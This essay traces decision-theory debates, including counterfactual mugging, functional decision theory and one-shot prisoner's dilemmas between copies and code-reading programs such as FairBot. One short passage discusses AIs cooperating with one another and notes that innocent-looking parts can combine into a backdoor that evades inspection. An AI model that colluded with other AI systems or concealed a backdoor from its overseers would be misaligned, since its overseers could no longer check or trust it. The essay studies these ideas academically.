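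In his example, someone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, you wake in a red room. If it lands heads, a googolplex copies of you (a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros) wake in green rooms and one more wakes in a red room. If you see red, UDT has you act as though the chance of tails were still 50%, although it is natural to think that the coin almost certainly landed tails, since on heads you would almost certainly have seen green. If everyone who sees a red room bets $1 on tails at even odds, exactly one person bets whichever way the coin landed, so the policy wins $1 half the time and loses $1 half the time.

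Yudkowsky thought the example could be read as a reason either to give up anthropic reasoning altogether or to accept the Self-Indication Assumption, a principle that gives more weight to possibilities containing more observers. Under that principle, heads gains a huge weight from its many copies, which exactly cancels the tiny chance that any one of them is in the red room. The example is therefore no objection for someone who already accepts the principle. The example also assumes that the copies care about their combined winnings, since the green-room copies get nothing from the bet.

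### What would you have bound yourself to do?

Academic philosophers were having a parallel debate. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster unless they can bind themselves in advance. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more leaves her slightly better off. So she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues blamed this on her inability to bind herself rather than on the theory.

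Meacham (2009) rejected that defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*, in a draft dated three months before Dai's post. Meacham argued that if Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, that only shows she would have been fine in a different situation, which doesn't help a theory that fails her in this one. Meacham then constructed a rule that avoids the disaster. The agent rates each complete strategy by her *initial* probabilities and utilities, then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes. This requires neither willpower nor an earlier commitment. Meacham called the rule committal decision theory, and an agent following its evidential form would pay Omega for the same reason that Dai's program does.

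Some of Meacham's readers asked why an agent should do what seemed reasonable according to her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. Meacham replied that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the question assumes standard decision theory. Meacham defended the new rule on the grounds that it gave more plausible verdicts in several cases, which won't persuade anyone who finds paying Omega implausible. Meacham also admitted that the rule has odd results. Under the rule, for example, an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to drink once there.

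Any rule of this kind has to say which beliefs count as initial. MBlume had raised essentially the same question in July 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*. Suppose that a marble in an urn replaces the coin and that the stakes are 1,000 units of utility either way. Omega pays if the marble is red and collects if it is blue. You have spent years gathering evidence about the marble, and your estimate has gone up and down. Omega now tells you that it is blue. If you judge by your estimate from a day when you thought red 60% likely, paying is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 units, but if you use one from a day when you thought it 40% likely, paying is worth −200.

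One reader said that you should use whatever probability you hold now, which would mean refusing, since you now know the marble is blue. Another compared the question to hindsight bias in the law, where a court has to judge how likely an accident looked before it happened. Dai's program has a definite answer because its list of worlds comes with fixed weights, but people have no such list. Meacham offered three candidates for the beliefs to use: the first beliefs the agent ever had, the beliefs she ought to have with no evidence at all, and the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her position. The choice among them hardly matters for Nesov's fair coin, but it could decide the answer for the marble.

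### A digit of pi

That September, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid if it were even. Before you heard the answer, odd and even seemed equally likely. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about a mathematical fact you have not worked out. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a digit of pi could not have been different.

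The change makes Omega's job harder. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega has to find out what you would do if it were even. Omega can't just run your program, because you might calculate the digit and see that it is odd. Nesov's Omega instead finds the part of the program that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "no", and runs the rest. Without this edit, the simulation would show payment from a program that pays only when it calculates an odd digit, even though that program would never pay when Omega really asked.

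Dai asked what Omega would do if the fact in question were that 1 is odd. He argued that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, so the result depends on how Omega edits you. If you knew its method, you would rewrite your own code to suit it. If such problems are allowed, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent. The difficulty disappears if Omega predicts only how you would respond to being *told* that the digit is even, since running your program on that message gives a definite result. Nesov replied that knowledge of a remote digit is stored in one place in the program, where Omega can change it, while the oddness of 1 affects nearly everything. His reply works for the program in his example, but it leaves the problem open for minds that don't keep such knowledge separate.

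A later LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, gives an argument for paying when the outcome depends on a digit of pi. An AI that can't calculate the millionth digit has to write a second program to face Omega in its place, and it will receive whatever that program wins. The second program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that would take the bet will therefore write a program that pays even when the digit looks as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. Reflective consistency then seems to require the AI to behave the same way.

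Some people working on UDT did not want that conclusion. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at Yudkowsky's research institute, starts from the view that a "stupid" agent, one that cannot calculate the digit, should agree to pay, and treats a "smart" agent as a separate case. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) supposes that Omega returns every week with the same coin, or the same digit, and asks for another $100. UDT keeps paying for ever, because by its original probabilities paying is still worth $4,950 on each visit. After 100 weeks the agent has handed over $10,000 and received nothing. The post suggests that by then you may feel foolish for helping a world that never existed.

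### Caring about worlds that are not real

An agent that doesn't care what happens in worlds other than its own can refuse to pay without making a mistake about probability. When a commenter took this position in 2009, someone replied that the commenter would not want his future self to share it. That makes such an agent reflectively inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the agent's later preferences are mistaken.

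A later commenter suggested a middle position, in which you care about the unrealised world somewhat less than the real one, and changed the prize from $10,000 to $101. A fully updateless agent still pays $100, for an average gain of 50 cents. If you count a dollar in the unrealised world as worth *k* dollars in this one, you should pay if 101*k* is more than 100, so *k* must be above 0.99. In Nesov's version *k* need only be above 0.01. Many people who would pay in the original puzzle may therefore care only a little about how things might have gone, much less than UDT requires.

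Two LessWrong contributors, Chris Leong and cousin_it, independently devised the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma as a case against caring only about the real world. Omega, a perfect predictor, asks you for $100 whichever way a coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
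| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |

Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead however the coin lands, and someone who never pays gets nothing. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts.

A critic replied that the case doesn't carry over to the mugging. Someone who pays on heads is very likely to be someone who would have paid on tails, so paying is linked to $10,000 in the real world. A person with no interest in unrealised worlds can pay for that reason alone. In Nesov's puzzle, paying brings no real benefit to anyone. Leong agreed that paying in one case doesn't commit you to paying in the other, but maintained that the new case refutes the common argument for refusing that you should ignore any possibility inconsistent with what you know. He also suggested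 asking for $200 on tails, so that willingness to pay on heads would no longer guarantee willingness to pay on tails. The critic's main point still holds after this change, because the reward in Leong's case is still real money.

Cousin_it's second argument used side bets. If Omega pays on heads and collects on tails, an agent who would pay can bet $5,050 on tails before the toss. On heads it gets $10,000 − $5,050, and on tails it gets $5,050 − $100, so it makes $4,950 either way. An agent who would refuse can't match this with any bet on a fair coin. Leong pointed out that in Nesov's puzzle nobody hears about the game in time to bet.

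### The argument in 2026

The dispute now centres on functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares say you should treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would give the best outcome.

Critics often attack FDT with a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left one, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would take the right box. FDT tells you to take the left box and die. As a policy, taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases, so it is better unless you value your life at more than $10<sup>26</sup>. The bomb makes the loss from following the policy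 far more vivid than Nesov's $100 does, but an agent who would take the left box should almost never see a bomb there, whereas someone who would pay Omega should expect to lose the toss half the time.

*Functional decision theory: not even wrong, also wrong* (2026) argues that if you know how the world is, and one option leaves you worse off, you should not take it. Like Parfit, it distinguishes useful dispositions from rational acts. The argument applies directly to anyone who has seen Omega's coin. One commenter replied that the argument assumes CDT and would equally favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That reply is too quick, because EDT refuses to pay Omega but still one-boxes when box B is closed.

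The post also argues that FDT gives no definite advice, because nobody can say how other computations would differ if a mathematical function had a different output. Dai made a similar objection to Nesov's example with the digit of pi. The objection is weaker for the mugging with an ordinary coin if Omega predicts by running an exact copy of your program.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) defends this kind of decision theory but gives up the claim that paying is rational in the usual sense. It proposes that you commit now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and then honour your past self's commitment. It names a later version of Meacham's theory as the closest academic relative of this view. It also argues that choosing good dispositions by their expected effects isn't enough to make you pay when the mugging uses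 a deterministic coin. Once you learn that the coin was always going to land against you, a rule that updates gives no weight to the other outcome, even when it is evaluating dispositions. Like the advance resolutions that Nesov's readers discussed, the proposal doesn't help someone who first considers the matter after losing the toss.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) takes up that last case with an AI that someone blackmails the moment it is created, before it can commit to anything. The post argues that refusing to pay the blackmailer makes sense only if you think that unrealised worlds count in some way, or that you might not be in the real one, and that the two sides should argue about this openly. A commenter answered that nobody demands metaphysics of poker players, who sometimes fold because their overall strategy requires it, even when raising looks better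 in that hand. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because in the equilibrium strategies the commenter had in mind, a player randomises only between moves with the same expected payoff against the opponent's strategy. Folding then costs nothing on average, whereas paying Omega costs $100 every time it asks.

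## Should you cooperate with a copy of yourself?

Omega has nothing to gain or lose from your choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the one predicting you is another player with interests of their own, and you are trying to predict them too. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the game in 1950, according to a column by Douglas Hofstadter, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). Each of two players decides whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In the one-shot version, they play only once and never meet again. Yudkowsky gave these payoffs in a 2008 essay, *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*:

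| | They cooperate | They defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for them | 0 for you, 5 for them |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for them | 2 for you, 2 for them |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 5 instead of 3. If they defect, defecting gets you 2 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever they do, which game theorists express by saying that it dominates cooperating. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 2, although both would have preferred 3.

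Yudkowsky objected that the usual story about two arrested criminals doesn't have these payoffs, because most people care somewhat about their partner. In his replacement, humanity and a machine whose only goal is more paperclips both need a scarce substance. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gets two paperclips. If both defect, one billion people live and the machine gets one paperclip. If only one side defects, it gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other side gets nothing. Few readers would feel guilty about cheating the machine, yet mutual cooperation saves a billion more people than mutual defection.

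Robin Hanson replied that the numbers in a payoff table are already supposed to include everything you care about, and that teachers say this but students mishear it. One reader worked out what this means for partly unselfish people. If each player cares half as much about the other's gain as about their own, a lone defector must gain 10 and the victim must lose 5 for the players' preferences to match the table. If both care equally about everyone's gains, the dilemma cannot arise, whatever the stakes, because they always agree about which outcome is better.

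### The copy in the other room

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in an identical room, with the same information. The copy will reason as you do and make the same choice. Only the two matching outcomes can occur, so cooperating gets you 3 and defecting gets you 2. The dominance argument depends on the payoffs of 5 and 0, which neither of you can receive.

Hofstadter extended this reasoning to people who are not copies and called it superrationality. If both players face the same problem and reason perfectly, they should reach the same answer. Knowing this, each should pick the answer that is best when both give it, which is to cooperate.

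The philosopher David Lewis had already connected the dilemma with Newcomb's problem in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In his version, each prisoner can take or leave a transparent box containing $1,000. If you leave yours, your partner receives $1,000,000. You therefore face Newcomb's problem, except that your million depends on whether your partner leaves their thousand, not on a prediction that you will leave yours.

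Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction need not come before your choice, as long as your choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that whether you get the million depends on some process that could have served as one. One such process is to build a replica of you and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it need not be very accurate. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as your fellow prisoner.

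The other player needs to resemble you only slightly in Lewis's game, but much more in Yudkowsky's, for cooperating to have the higher average payoff. Suppose the other player matches your choice with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. With Lewis's payoffs, leaving the thousand has the higher average when *p* is above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. With Yudkowsky's, cooperating averages 3*p* and defecting averages 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Lewis's general formula for the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is what you gain by defecting divided by what the other player's cooperation is worth to you. The thresholds differ because *r* is 0.001 in Lewis's game and 2/3 in Yudkowsky's.

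Lewis would defect in both games, however alike the players were, because your choice has no effect on your partner's. CDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of the theory that succeeded TDT, applies this reasoning to a woman and her clone. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. The paper argues that confessing is rational, even though two clones who irrationally stayed silent would each serve four fewer years than two who confessed.

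Leslie (1991) answered Lewis by proposing that you "quasi-cause" what your double does. *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (Woodward 2006) rejected Lewis's identification of the two problems. For an exact copy, though, CDT and TDT disagree about what to hold fixed. Under CDT, you hold the copy's choice fixed while you consider changing your own, so if the copy cooperates, you compare 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating. Under TDT, both choices change together, so you compare 2 for defecting with 3 for cooperating.

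### Another player is not Omega

Wei Dai discussed the limits of the comparison in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 April 2009. Yudkowsky later agreed with Dai that the incentives differ and that this may make the dilemma's logical structure more complicated. Omega follows a stated rule and gains nothing by outwitting you. Another player who is confident that you will cooperate can gain 2 by defecting, and so has a reason to look for a way to defect while you cooperate. Yudkowsky suggested treating the decision to look for such a way as a defection, or as a defection with some probability. This works well against an exact copy, which would start looking at the same moment as you, but is less convincing against someone who only thinks similarly and might start looking when you don't.

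In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky wrote that two TDT agents will cooperate if it is common knowledge between them that both are TDT agents, because each expects the other's reasoning to mirror its own. A commenter objected that if you may argue from symmetry, you don't need a new decision theory. The reply was that TDT allows this argument but CDT does not.

Someone else pointed out that identical strategies need not produce identical choices, since two players might each toss a coin and get different results. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, though, copies have no reason to randomize. If each cooperates with probability *q*, independently of the other, each gets an average payoff of 2 + *q*, which is highest when both always cooperate.

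In a later discussion, one contributor accepted that an AI should cooperate with another AI that turned out to have the same code, but guessed that the connection between any two living humans is negligible. Nobody in these exchanges had measured that connection. Yudkowsky's game has a threshold of 83%, so a weak resemblance would not justify cooperating in it, though it could in Lewis's.

### Programs that read each other's code

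*Re-formalizing PD*, a 2009 post by cousin_it, removes the need to guess whether an opponent will cooperate. It describes a tournament between computer programs, each of which receives the other's source code before choosing. A program can begin with a fixed block of code that checks whether the opponent's program starts with exactly the same block. If it does, the program cooperates, and otherwise it runs whatever other strategy its author wants. Because the block runs first, any opponent that starts with it is certain to cooperate too.

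Cousin_it at first predicted a chain reaction in which every author would add the block because it had no downside, but withdrew the prediction after a reader noticed that a program with the block can never exploit another program that has it. It still seemed true that once everyone uses such a program, nobody does better by switching to another.

LaVictoire (2014) traces versions of the idea that predate the forum and credits Moshe Tennenholtz with reproducing the result in 2004. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither author could gain by submitting a different program. Such cooperation is fragile when it requires identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding an irrelevant comment to one of two matching programs makes the other defect. Cousin_it's version allows differences after the shared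 block but not inside it.

Simulating the opponent seems more flexible, but a program that runs its opponent and copies the answer will never finish against itself, since each run starts another. In cousin_it's second tournament, programs could not read code but could run simulations and generate random numbers. He asked whether any program could do better under these rules than one that always defects.

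The main objection to the first tournament was that it is not a prisoner's dilemma. Someone has to guarantee that the code you read is the code your opponent will run, and two suspects in separate cells have no one to do that. Cousin_it agreed that it was a different game but thought it might fit real agents better, because they usually know something about each other. Another reader added that even genuine code is not enough, because the same instruction could mean "if equal" on one machine and "if not equal" on another.

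Participants discussed whether AIs could check each other. One suggested random inspections. Another replied that parts that each look innocent can combine to form a backdoor, and that governments had long worried about this in their own computers without solving it. He thought it more sensible to call cooperation between AIs a possibility that depends on future technology than to predict it confidently.

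### I will if you will if I will

If the other player would cooperate whatever you did, you would get 5 by defecting, so predicting that they will cooperate isn't enough reason to cooperate yourself. In his July post, Yudkowsky therefore wanted to cooperate only with someone who would cooperate *if and only if* they predicted that he would. But the other player wants the same assurance about him. His choice depends on how theirs depends on his, which depends on how his depends on theirs, and so on without end.

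Two similar agents can cut this reasoning short because each expects the other to end up making the same choice. They need only compare the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 2 for mutual defection. Yudkowsky had no method for agents with different choices or different positions. TDT could handle another agent whose behaviour was a simple function of your own choice, like Omega or the driver in the desert, but not one whose behaviour depended on *how* you would respond to it.

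Even the symmetrical game becomes harder if players can randomise. One contributor pointed out that mutual cooperation is then only one of many efficient outcomes, and that choosing among them is a bargaining problem. Suppose that you always cooperate and I defect one time in ten. I average 3.2 and you average 2.7, which is still more than the 2 you would get from mutual defection. You would remain better off as long as I defected less than a third of the time. Because the game is symmetrical, it seems that we should both get 3, but symmetry can't guide the choice when the players' positions differ.

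Yudkowsky's post included another case, which Hanson had put to him, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Any majority that forms can be outbid. Suppose six agents agree to take a sixth each. Two of them can then offer an eighth each to the four who have nothing, and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six gain. But the other four members of the original majority now have nothing, and two of the agents with an eighth can join them to take a sixth each.

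A commenter replied that cooperative game theorists call this an empty core, meaning that every division leaves some group that could do better by itself. Any six agents can take the whole pie, so a division with no such group would have to give the whole pie to every group of six. The other four would then get nothing, and since every agent belongs to some group of four, everyone would get nothing, which is a contradiction. Other commenters expected an equal split if bargaining took time or used up resources, though one noted that in standard bargaining models the more patient players tend to get more. The empty core explains why Yudkowsky could not find a stable majority, but it doesn't show what ideal agents would do.

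### Should you build a defector?

In August, Dai posed a version of the problem that symmetry does not obviously solve. Omega asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs face some puzzles alone, such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each designer receives their own AI's total score. Dai thought the designers, whose decisions were independent, should want their AIs to defect. But a TDT agent that knew it was facing another would cooperate, so the designers would have to add an exception, which a good decision theory should not need.

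Yudkowsky denied that the decisions were independent. Dai had argued in general terms that defecting was smart, so he must expect both designers to follow that argument. In Yudkowsky's view, anyone who predicts that the others will defect is already guessing at their code. He thought holding the other designer's choice constant was the same mistake as holding the contents of Newcomb's boxes constant.

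Dai then imagined a designer with a brain lesion that makes him defect but doesn't otherwise affect his abilities. If everyone else builds cooperators, he wins every game. A defender of cooperation replied that this man was merely lucky. Someone who deliberately gave himself such a lesion would be choosing to defect, and similar people would make the same choice.

That answers Dai if nearly everyone reasons alike, which Dai doubted. If a fraction *f* of the population reasons as TDT agents do and the rest always defect, a TDT agent that can't tell them apart averages 3*f* when its kind cooperates and 2 when its kind defects. Cooperating does better only if *f* is above two thirds, and even then the defectors score higher than the cooperators. A habitual defector also has no reason to change if it can't prove that it has changed. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, agreeing that a pure CDT agent,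 like his agent that revises its rule at seven in the morning, would cooperate only with those who had seen its new code.

In Dai's next example, Omega has built two TDT agents that can't alter themselves, and you submit a third program, whose code they may read. Omega picks two of the three to play, without telling them whom they face. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose you submit a program that always defects. Each TDT agent then has an even chance of facing it or the other TDT agent. Cooperating gets the TDT agents 2.5 on average and defecting gets them 1, so they cooperate, and your program gets 6 instead of the 5 that a TDT program would have got.

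Yudkowsky answered that TDT was not meant for this class of problems, because the other agents respond to how you decide, not just to what you decide. He also asked what would happen if they refused to cooperate whenever you submitted a defector. You would then get 1 instead of 6, and would do better to submit a cooperator. But refusing would also lower their own average from 2.5 to 1. Both sides would like to commit to a policy first and leave the other to adapt, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Yudkowsky listed the question of who moves first as another open problem.

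### A proof of cooperation

The next advance was programs that reason about what their opponents will do instead of comparing text. *AI cooperation in practice* explored this idea on the forum in July 2010, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed it into a general framework. The 2014 paper's simplest example, FairBot, reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

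Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each might seem to be waiting for the other. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates and therefore cooperates too, which makes *P* true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves *P*, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

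Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is written quite differently or one contains a stray comment. A defector cannot exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector cooperates. A player who replaces FairBot with a defector therefore gets 2 instead of 3, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same equilibrium in work on multi-agent systems. The original FairBot may search for a proof forever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a version that only searches proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of this version still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

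FairBot avoids the regress because its condition for cooperating is weaker than Yudkowsky's. It cooperates with any program it can prove will cooperate with it. That includes a program that always cooperates, against which FairBot scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues also built PrudentBot, which comes closer to Yudkowsky's condition because it also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

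Simulation also turned out to work. In AXRP's episode 49 (2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld discusses programs that simulate each other without looping forever. The basic version cooperates without simulating with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that. When it plays against itself, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/*ε* steps on average, and the result is always cooperation. Against a defector, its average payoff is 2(1 − *ε*), slightly less than it would get by always defecting. This is a good answer to the question cousin_it left open about his second tournament.

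All these results assume that the code is genuine. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) extends the approach to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. But a company may not follow its bylaws. The results also don't determine how to share unequal gains, so they don't settle how to divide Hanson's pie. And they don't apply to Dai's two designers, whose AIs cannot read each other. *Math for AI safety* still treats defection as dominant between players who are opaque to each other. Anyone who wants those designers to build cooperators has to argue, as Yudkowsky did in 2009, that they think enough alike.
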